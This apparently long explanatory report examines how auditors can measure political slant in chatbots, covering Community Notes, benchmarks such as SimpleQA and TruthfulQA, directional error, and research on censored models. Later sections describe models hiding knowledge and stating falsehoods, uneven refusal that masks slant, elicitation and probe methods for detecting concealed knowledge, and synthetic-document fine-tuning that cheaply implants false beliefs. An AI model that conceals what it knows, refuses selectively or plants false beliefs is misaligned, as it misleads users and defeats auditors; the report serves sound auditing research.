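Suppose that 90 raters stand at −1 on this scale and 10 at +1, that none is unusually generous, and that *m* is 0.3. The 90 all rate a note helpful (1) and the 10 all rate it unhelpful (0). The values that fit best are *h* = 0.2 and *q* = −0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. Majority rule would have published this note with 90% approval, but the algorithm attributes most of its support to its political position and does not. If all 100 raters had approved, *h* would have been 0.7. (The real calculation includes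 corrections that this example ignores.)

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the change. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps but rated one another's notes more negatively. The notes may also have improved, but this is less certain. Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, and the average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.155).

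The system also gives its most active raters disproportionate influence. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of the 152,565 notes that X would otherwise have displayed, 4,587 (3%) disappeared. The most active raters were also the most partisan.

The larger problem for an auditor is that the algorithm leaves out accurate notes. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite research in which only about 10% of notes were published, and a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes failed to get enough agreement. A verifiably true claim can still be too divisive to pass. If someone wrote a note about the soldiers' letters and descendants of the regiment voted it down, its absence would not be evidence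 against the letters. Published notes are therefore useful evidence about settled facts and fair wording, but an auditor should not infer anything from the lack of one.

A reference that gives both sides a say can still produce unequal results. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, counted the Community Notes on X that reached "helpful" status between January 2023 and June 2024. Of the notes on partisans' posts, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more overall. Volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, so the ratio is not an exact measure of who spreads more falsehoods. But a model that always agreed with Community Notes would correct Republicans much more often, and requiring equal totals from it would create false balance.

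### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts can be checked against later events without anyone having to trust a panel. The auditor asks the model for probabilities, waits, and compares them with what happened. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it rates as 70% likely will occur.

Scoring predictions separately by which side the outcome would please can expose a slant that an overall score hides. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 200 events, half of which would please the left and half the right. If 55 of the events the left wants happen and 85 of the events the right wants happen, the total is 140 out of 200, or exactly 70%. The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it overestimated the chances of what the left wanted and underestimated the chances of what the right wanted. If the events are independent, chance alone would rarely move either group's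 result more than about nine points from 70%.

The model must commit to an answer before the outcome is known and must not be able to look it up. Barmettler's test of models on Swiss referendums may not have met this condition. The method is also slow, and it can't show what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

Even after a forecast is resolved, people can dispute whether it came true because they disagree about what its words mean. In 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket wagered on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a matching black jacket and trousers that several news outlets called a suit. Under the site's resolution process, the outfit did not count as one, which infuriated many people who had bet "yes." A forecast about crime would have the same weakness if it depended on a statistic whose definition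 people dispute.

### Reporting the disagreement itself

An auditor can keep a panel's judgements as a distribution instead of reducing them to one correct answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, which studies which politically loaded facts end up in the answers of systems that draw on retrieved news articles. Five annotators judged each of 594 factual statements, taken from sets of three articles, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. For each statement, they saw accounts based on the other two articles and decided whether including it could sway a reader, so even a true statement could count as biased.

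The annotators' agreement on the same judgements was 0.46 by one common measure and 0.29 by another. Lai and colleagues call the resulting labels "a reference signal, not uncontested ground truth". To cover all 1,907 questions in the dataset, they had a language model estimate what share of a five-person panel would call each statement biased, and adjusted some estimates with a second classifier. They labelled a statement biased if the estimate reached 0.30.

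This cut-off discards much of the estimate's useful information, because a statement that 31% of people would object to gets the same label as one that everybody would object to. An auditor could report the shares instead, though a real panel of five gives only a rough estimate of them. If 30% of the population would call a statement biased, there is a 17% chance that nobody on a random panel of five would, and a 16% chance that a majority would.

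The auditor should also record each objector's party, because the overall share of objections doesn't show whether the panel split along party lines. Suppose half of a balanced panel calls "massacre" a biased description of Tarn Hill. If the objectors come equally from both parties, the word is doubtful for everyone. If they include all the Republicans and none of the Democrats, the word is partisan.

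A distribution like this is a sensible reference for values and wording, where much of what the auditor wants to know is how people react. It can mislead on facts, because the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. If 30% of the public wrongly believed that the soldiers fired first at Eskmoor, a chatbot should not put the chance that they did at 30%.

### Concepts that people will always contest

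Some disputes persist because the parties disagree about a concept. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of such concepts, including art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts differently. One person may call a country democratic because its voters can remove the government, while another may disagree because most citizens have little influence between elections. Each knows that others use the word differently and defends their own use of it.

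Gallie thought that no argument could settle such a dispute for everyone, but that good arguments and evidence could still support each position and even give a person sound reasons to change sides. He also set conditions that many heated disputes do not meet, such as the requirement that all parties trace their use of the concept back to an example whose authority they accept. Two people who merely attach different meanings to a word are confused, and a definition will help them.

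If Gallie is right, an auditor should not mark a model wrong for using one reasonable conception of democracy. The auditor can still check whether the model applies the same conception to left-wing and right-wing governments, and whether its answers mention that others exist. "Political neutrality" may also be a concept of this kind, since it combines accuracy, balance and tone, and the companies weigh these differently in their tests. If so, better measurement would not produce a score that everyone had to accept.

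### Choosing which errors to risk

Values can also affect judgments about plain questions of fact. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we should demand stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

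An auditor faces the same decision. Let *q* be the probability that a model's answer is false, *a* the harm of failing a true answer, and *b* the harm of passing a false one. Failing the answer has an expected harm of (1 − *q*) × *a*, and passing it has an expected harm of *q* × *b*. The auditor should therefore fail it only when *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the evidence from Tarn Hill makes it 60% likely that the soldiers fired first, so the chatbot's claim that the miners did has a *q* of 0.6. If wrongly accusing a developer of falsehood is as bad as missing a falsehood, the threshold is 0.5 and the answer fails. If the wrongful accusation is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and the answer passes. The two auditors reach different verdicts from the same evidence only because they weigh the harms differently.

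Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Auditors can largely follow this advice by publishing their estimate of *q* and showing how the results change with the threshold.

The advice does not remove values entirely, because producing the data also requires judgements about error. Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with a study of whether the chemical dioxin causes liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying the borderline slides meant choosing between the risk of missing a danger and the risk of a false alarm. People who compile datasets of political violence make a similar choice with every ambiguous attack,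 before an auditor uses the totals to judge Grok.

### Why disagreement does not abolish facts

Realists argue that people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer, so disagreement alone does not mean that an audit can only compare opinions. Hannah Arendt made this point in *Truth and Politics* (1967) with a story about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War. When asked what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war, Clemenceau replied that he did not know, but that they would certainly not say that Belgium had invaded Germany.

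Paul Boghossian argues in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that although our interests affect which descriptions of the world we use, it does not follow that they determine whether a description is true. For example, politics may influence whether someone compares political violence by incidents or by deaths. But once that person has chosen a definition and a period, the number of deaths does not depend on anyone's politics, even if nobody can establish it exactly.

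The realist argument does not tell an auditor what the facts are. Rudner could accept all of it and still ask how much evidence is enough. Arendt also warned that facts are fragile, because those in power can destroy the records and silence the witnesses we rely on to know them. If the archive had burned down, it would still be true that the soldiers either fired first or did not, but nobody could have found out which.

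The argument does support checking whether a chatbot's confidence fits the evidence, which an auditor can do without resolving the dispute. The evidence from Tarn Hill does not justify certainty about who fired first, so a chatbot that flatly blames either the miners or the soldiers makes an error, even if it names the right side. At Eskmoor, three independent accounts agree, so a chatbot that says nobody can know what happened makes an error too.

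## Can factual accuracy benchmarks tell slant from error?

An auditor may not need to build a reference for settled facts. Developers already use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, to measure how often their models get facts right. But the people who write benchmarks usually pick questions whose answers nobody disputes, and the score measures how many errors a model made, not which side those errors favoured.

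### How benchmark writers choose questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. An annotator wrote each question, with an answer and a link to a supporting web page. The question had to have a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get it wrong. A second annotator then answered it without seeing the first answer. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second annotator judged the answer open to dispute, or if all the sources came from one website.

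They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. It removes near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), drops questions whose sources conflict, and favours the hardest of the rest. It also drops 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict AI companies' use of those pages. If those publishers lean one way politically, this step changed the test's political mix.

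Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that about 18% of the final questions in the research group's version of the test concern politics. But a question about politics need not divide people politically. One item asks who governed the Indian state of Assam in the spring of 1949, and people of any ideology can accept the answer.

The question "In what year did soldiers and miners exchange fire at Tarn Hill?" would pass every step. All the chatbots that blamed the miners would answer it correctly, whatever had gone into their training. The question "Who fired first?" should fail because historians disagree, but it could pass by mistake if both annotators found websites that repeat the inquiry's report. Their answers would match, and the answer key would list the miners as having fired first. SimpleQA is especially vulnerable to this error because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of its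 questions.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) comes closer to ideological disputes. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, including who really caused the 9/11 attacks and what cold weather shows about global warming. Lin and colleagues took the true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source, and two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of those answers. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models generally did worst, which is what Lin and colleagues expected if models learn popular falsehoods from their training text.

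TruthfulQA's usefulness for auditing slant depends heavily on which misconceptions it includes. If 30 were popular on the right and 10 on the left, a model that repeated all the left's misconceptions would lose fewer marks than one that repeated all the right's. TruthfulQA also counts "no comment" as truthful, although it measures informativeness separately. A model that refused every question embarrassing to one side would therefore get full marks for truthfulness on those questions.

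### What the scores measure

Haas and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that modern models score too high for it to tell them apart. Models still had room to improve on SimpleQA Verified in December 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have kept using it, and *Thomson* (2026), an August paper on continually training large models, includes it among its factuality tests. On a newer 6,000-question test from Artificial Analysis, which deducts marks for wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in early 2026 with only 33.

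Models score higher when they can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores on separate question sets for memory and search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. But a score with search is weaker evidence of what the model learned in training.

A model answering from memory can score low because it declines to answer, as well as because it doesn't know the answers. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%.

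Instructing a model to answer every question makes accuracy easier to compare, but it can hide uneven refusal. A model that normally declines questions embarrassing to one side will guess instead, and the refusals disappear from the results. An auditor should run the test with and without the instruction and count refusals separately for each side.

### Counting the direction of errors

An auditor can learn more from the same answers by recording whom each error favours. Suppose a model answers *n* questions and gets *a* of them wrong in side A's favour and *b* wrong in side B's favour. Its directional error is (*a* − *b*)/*n*. In this invented example, two models answer 200 questions:

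| | Right | Wrong in A's favour | Wrong in B's favour | Accuracy | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 180 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Model Y | 180 | 19 | 1 | 90% | 9 points |

A ranking by accuracy would place the two models level, although nearly all of model Y's mistakes help the same side.

Small differences can arise by chance. If each of 20 errors were equally likely to favour either side, a split of 19 to 1 or wider would occur about once in 25,000 tests. A split of 13 to 7 or wider, which gives a directional error of at least 3 points, would occur in about a quarter of tests. The split must be at least 15 to 5 to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Accurate models are harder to audit because they make fewer errors. A model that gets 99% of answers right makes only two errors in 200 questions, so the auditor would need about 2,000 questions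 to collect 20.

Few existing benchmark questions are suitable, because getting a fact such as a birthday wrong doesn't favour either side. The auditor needs equal numbers of facts that are unwelcome to each side. Directional error also counts only false answers, so a model that leaves out the soldiers' letters but makes no false statements scores zero.

### Why the questions must be equally hard

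Suppose the 100 facts unwelcome to side A concern obscure court rulings, while the 100 unwelcome to side B are in standard textbooks. A model with no slant might get 81 of the obscure facts right and 99 of the familiar ones. It would make 19 errors in A's favour and one in B's, like model Y.

An auditor can match questions for difficulty by giving them all to several other models and pairing questions that equal shares of those models get right, but this fails if the other models have the same slant as the one being audited. If they all tend to get facts unwelcome to side A wrong, the auditor will classify those facts as hard and pair them with facts unwelcome to side B that really are obscure. The slant would then not show up in the results. This is a realistic risk, given the shared asymmetries that Amayuelas and colleagues found.

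Test makers in education have a similar problem. If boys do worse than girls on an exam question, the question may be unfair, or the boys may know less about the subject. Test makers therefore compare boys and girls with the same overall score. They call any remaining gap on the question differential item functioning, and it suggests the question measures something besides knowledge of the subject.

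A common method is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted for educational testing in the 1980s. Suppose 80% of the girls and 50% of the boys who scored 30 out of 40 got a question right. The girls' odds of success are 4 to 1 and the boys' are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The procedure calculates this ratio at every score level and takes a weighted average. A result near 1 means girls and boys with the same score have, on average, about the same odds of answering the question correctly.

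An auditor could apply the idea to voters by giving political questions to Democrats and Republicans who do equally well on neutral ones. A large gap between the parties' success rates on a question would show that it tests party loyalty as well as knowledge. Averaging the two rates would estimate the question's difficulty without letting either party's beliefs dominate. The auditor could then pair facts unwelcome to Democrats with facts unwelcome to Republicans that have similar averages.

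The same idea works for models. The auditor finds a comparison model that does as well as the suspect model on neutral questions, then gives both models the political questions. If the suspect model does worse than the other only on facts unwelcome to side A, difficulty can't easily explain it, because both models answered the same questions. But the auditor would miss a slant that both models share.

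### What the fact-checking studies found

Few studies of political fact-checking by models measure directional error, though several come close. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. It scored the models on macro F1, which averages performance over the six ratings and is 1 for a perfect match.

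Without web search or supplied sources, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Built-in reasoning raised scores little and in one case lowered them. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it lowered the scores of Gemini models. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

That last result is less impressive than it looks, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The right article was among the summaries at least 96% of the time, so a model could succeed by finding and copying the verdict. Web search often offered the same shortcut. GPT-4o with search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

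Macro F1 treats an overly lenient verdict on a Republican the same as one on a Democrat. But PolitiFact names the source of each claim, and DeVerna and colleagues have published their data, so an auditor could calculate which party the errors favoured.

DeVerna and colleagues report that the GPT models mostly cited reliable sources that leaned left. They measured a website's lean by which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter, from −1 for only Democrats to +1 for only Republicans. PolitiFact itself scored −0.3. This score describes a site's audience and does not show that its articles are wrong. The study leaves open whether the pattern comes from a biased search system or from a link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources.

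*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a reference that partisans can accept, the positions that German parties themselves stated on 38 proposals for a voting-advice website before the 2024 European election. The researchers wrote questions with a false premise about a party's position, such as whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls. The AfD supports such controls, so the right response is to correct the premise.

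GPT-4o did so in 60.5% of its responses about the AfD and 39.9% of those about the left-wing party Die Linke. The figure was about 26% for both the centre-left SPD and the centre-right CDU/CSU. Lachenmaier and colleagues note that this could look like the familiar left-wing bias. But GPT-4o also knew the two right-wing parties' positions better, and it may challenge users more about controversial parties.

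The gap between parties is much smaller when the comparison includes only positions that GPT-4o appeared to know. The researchers had also asked it directly about each position six times. Where it was right all six times, it corrected the false premise in all three of its responses for 57% of the AfD questions, 52% for Die Linke, 50% for the SPD and 46% for the CDU/CSU. These figures count questions while the earlier ones count responses, so they are not directly comparable, but the parties are clearly closer together.

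It is also unclear which parties the remaining gap favours. GPT-4o accurately corrected false premises about the AfD more often than those about the other parties, so it was less likely to leave the AfD misrepresented. To measure directional error, an auditor would have to record whether each false premise flattered or damaged the party.

On the direct questions, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only 63.6% when it was "no". If most of the questions unwelcome to one side had the answer "no", a general tendency to answer "yes" would look like a slant. Matched sets of questions therefore need the same mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

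Using the same claim twice gives the closest match. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed models PolitiFact claims as social media posts and changed only details of the person posting. The study focused on the poster's job. Post-training increased doubt of people with lower-status jobs by less than one percentage point in the two models trained with Tülu 3, an open recipe. It had no such effect in the usable models that Meta, Alibaba and Mistral had post-trained, and none of seven commercial models tested in October 2026 showed the effect.

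In a secondary test on 552 politically neutral claims, some posters called themselves a "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". Post-training shifted suspicion towards the Republicans in Llama 3.1 and in the Tülu 3 model built on the same base, and towards the Democrats in OLMo 2. The largest shift, in the Tülu 3 model, was about 2.5 percentage points for a claim the model was unsure about. The other two were about one point, no larger than the biggest shift training caused in a model's reaction to a poster's favourite colour, so only the Tülu 3 result is clearly distinguishable from noise.

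This design removes the problem of difficulty, but it tests only whom a model believes. A model would pass even if it wrongly blamed the miners of Tarn Hill no matter who was posting.

### Training for truth, and a shift to the left

Even training on plain facts may change a model's politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Reward models score an assistant's answers during post-training, so a slant in one can spread to the assistant.

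To measure political lean in reward models, researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a legal requirement for paid family leave, and the right-leaning one leaves the matter to employers. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. This was not very surprising, because the people who supplied those preferences might have leaned left.

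The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, statements based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of the base model Pythia on each dataset and repeated every run five times with different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

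Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content in the datasets or shared wording could explain the lean. Political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed it before training the models discussed above. They also trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. If true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared certain words, this model should have shown the same lean. It did for the facts written by language models, but not clearly for the other three datasets.

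The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty.

### Three explanations for the shift

The datasets may still be skewed in ways the checks missed. Many of the false statements based on Wikipedia are oddly restrictive, such as the claim that an actress "has only ever been an author". Some of the right-leaning statements are restrictive too, including one that limits marriage to a man and a woman. The three-word model could detect a shared word such as "only", but a larger model might learn a more general link between restriction and falsehood. The left-leaning statements in the published sample also tend to describe benefits, while several right-leaning ones are warnings about harm or waste.

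Alternatively, the base model may have already learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning positions. Encyclopedias, journals and reports might express such positions more often than other text does. Training the model to reward factual statements would then also raise the scores it gives left-leaning ones.

The third explanation is that the left-leaning statements are more often true. Some of the statements make factual claims, for instance that a universal basic income discourages work. But most of the pairs in the published sample are about what people or governments should do. A science dataset can't show that employers should offer paid leave or that the death penalty is justified, yet the truth-trained models favoured the right-leaning side on the death penalty. A real difference in how often the statements are true could therefore explain only part of the result.

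Three experiments would help to separate the explanations, which could all be partly correct:

| Experiment | If the datasets are skewed | If the base model learned an association | If the facts are asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on true and false statements matched for style and politics | Lean disappears | Lean remains | Lean remains |
| Change the politics of the pre-training corpus and keep the truth dataset | Lean remains | Lean follows the corpus | Lean remains |
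| Test only on statements of value | Lean remains | Lean remains | Lean disappears |

Later evidence is indirect but mostly supports a learned association. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's training corpus leaned left, and Graham and colleagues showed in an economics experiment that training on one subject can activate political associations in another.

AlDahoul and Zaki's results weakly support the same conclusion. Post-training made all their models better at telling true claims from false ones, but it did not make them all more inclined to doubt Republicans. The direction of the shift seemed to depend on the base model. But the claims in that test were politically neutral, so the results do not show how the models would judge political statements.

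If truthfulness training shifts a model to the left, the direction of its errors could show whether the shift makes it more accurate. An auditor would give the model matched factual questions before and after the training. If the model moves left only because it has learned more facts, its errors in the left's favour should not increase. If they do increase, the training has also taught it to accept false claims because they sound left-leaning.

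## Does the model know more than it says?

Answer keys, experts and panels give the auditor a reference outside the model. The auditor can also compare the model's answers with what the model has learned. Suppose a chatbot answers that the miners fired first at Tarn Hill, but other evidence about the chatbot shows that it internally treats the soldiers as more likely to have fired first. Its answer then misrepresents what it has learned, and an auditor can establish this without finding out who fired first.

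Researchers who write that a model "knows" or "believes" a claim usually mean more than that the model can state it. A model trained on newspapers from several countries can produce contradictory accounts of the same event. To count as a belief, a claim should also affect the model's other answers, and the model should maintain it when challenged.

### Censored topics in Chinese models

To test methods for finding suppressed knowledge, researchers need a model known to have some. Earlier studies mostly trained a model to keep a secret, but such artificial secrets may be easier to detect than real ones. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used publicly released models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.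 But they sometimes answer the same questions accurately, so they must have learned the information.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet and COVID. They put each question to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B five times and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for accuracy. They kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, with a cap on each topic, and used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored higher than a falsehood, so we can learn little from the test about questions that a model always refuses.

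The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. The researchers split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question.

Each audited model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and recorded which facts the answer stated, omitted or contradicted. In ordinary use, Qwen3-32B averaged 43 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged 17, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.

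### What elicitation recovered

Some of the elicitation methods changed only the text around the question. The researchers told the model to be honest, first showed it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, or had it continue a document instead of answering as an assistant. Other methods changed the model itself, either by adding a pattern associated with truthfulness to its internal activity (steering) or by training it on honest answers about unrelated subjects (fine-tuning).

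| Method | Qwen3-32B: facts stated per answer | Qwen3-32B: answers contradicting a fact | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts stated per answer | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers contradicting a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be honest | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Unrelated truthful answers first | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
| Continuing a document | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
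| Steering | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

No method worked best on both models, and none removed all the false answers. Having the model write the user's next message had worked well on models that researchers had trained to keep secrets, but here it lowered both honesty scores. An auditor who chose a method by its record on those artificial models could therefore pick a poor one.

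Collecting repeated answers also helps reveal what a model knows. Over ten ordinary answers, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, and the best method raised this to 86%. For the smaller model, fine-tuning on honesty raised the share from 26% to 73%. Having larger models continue a document also raised their honesty scores, from 15 to 83 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 27 to 76 for Qwen3.5-397B.

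None of the methods supplied material about the censored topics, so the recovered facts must already have been in the models. But appeals to honesty may not explain the gains, because showing a model random chat exchanges or fine-tuning it on an ordinary set of instructions also made its answers more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by weakening the censorship.

The results from having the model continue a document are the hardest to interpret. The document contrasted a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one, which strongly hinted at which account to give. A model could follow that hint and write what a Western critic would say, whether or not it treats that as true. The gains from unrelated examples and from fine-tuning are better evidence of suppressed knowledge because those methods give no such hint.

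### Whose facts were they?

OpenAI's models wrote and selected the questions and supplied the reference facts. Google's model checked the facts and graded the answers. The "honesty score" therefore measures agreement with an account shared by two American companies' models, and GPT-4.1 mini's score of 94 mostly reflects its agreement with itself.

This hardly matters for many of the facts. One reference fact is that people use the image of "Tank Man" to remember the Tiananmen protests, which can be confirmed without an American model. The problem is greater for a question such as how many people died in the famine of the Great Leap Forward, since historians' estimates range from about 15 million to 55 million. If GPT-4.1 mini gave one figure often enough and Gemini accepted it, a Chinese model that gave another reputable estimate could be marked as contradicting a fact. A Chinese model also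 gets no credit for including anything that the American models leave out.

An auditor in Beijing could build the same test with reference facts from DeepSeek, and GPT-4.1 mini would probably score low. It would be more informative to check whether elicitation moved GPT-4.1 mini towards the Chinese account. If it did not, but did move Qwen towards the American account, only Qwen would have shown signs of containing a second account. The choice of reference matters much less to the claim that a model is concealing something than to the claim that its answers are false.

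*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) uses a reference that does not come from a model, a set of 31 facts about sensitive Chinese topics checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic work. An auditor who distrusts Western media would still object to this reference. The tests also suggest that a model can suppress some facts about a topic but not others. An eight-billion-parameter model strongly preferred the true statement that the Chinese government used military force against protesters in 1989, but it preferred a false alternative over the true statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre.

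Paired prompts do not require reference facts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matches 32 prompts about China with Western parallels, such as Tiananmen with the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970. For 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China but not its parallel. This is strong evidence of uneven treatment, but it does not show what the models would otherwise have said.

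### Asking the model to mark its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model one of its answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed. Guessing would score 50%.

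Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. The smaller model flagged 96% of its untruthful answers and 29% of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% and 96% on the same answers. The larger censored model was almost as good at detecting falsehoods in its own answers as an uncensored model was.

The models did worse when the researchers asked them directly whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B scored 75%. The smaller model scored 34% because it reported problems in half of its truthful answers but only a fifth of its untruthful ones. A model may have learned to defend its own answers without learning to defend the same text when it comes from someone else.

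These scores probably overstate the method's accuracy, since the researchers left out answers whose honesty score conflicted with the facts. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where most answers are true. If one answer in ten were untruthful, nearly half of Qwen3-32B's flags would be wrong. Still, a model that rejects its own answer has contradicted itself, so an auditor can use the method without any reference facts.

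### Reading the model's internal activity

A white-box auditor can look for the same contradiction with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total is high for one kind of text and low for another.

Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on 306 pairs of identical statements by the model, one made after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored topics, the probe scored 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. It was no more accurate than asking the model, and for Qwen3-32B it wrongly flagged 43% of truthful answers. However, it takes little compute and does not depend on what the model will write.

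Casademunt and colleagues take the result as more evidence that the models internally represent whether their censored statements are true. But the statement in their published example, that the blue whale is the largest mammal, is true under both instructions. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, which is related to falsehood but not the same thing.

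*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity. If researchers train a probe only on cases in which the model gives the right answer, as expected, then the true answer is also what the model is supposed to say in every example. The probe could have learned to detect either truth or what the model is supposed to say. In a censored model, what the model is supposed to say can be false, and a probe that had learned to detect that would label the official line as true.

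In the paper's experiments, such probes scored close to 0 on deceptive answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases, with varying codes for the answers, raised the score to 1. An auditor needs some settled facts to build that mixture, so the training data still depends on an outside reference, though it can be limited to facts that nobody disputes.

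Probes can also fail when the setting changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs and found that one trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in conversations.

### When the false belief is sincere

All these methods test for a difference between what a model says and what it treats as true. The model with the implanted falsehood has no such difference, because it treats the falsehood as true.

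Researchers can now implant such beliefs. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a false claim as true, and the target model then trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. The target model usually began to adopt a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

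The researchers implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how deeply the model had absorbed them. For example, after being taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write software for an oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature should affect both answers, although neither task is a direct question about it.

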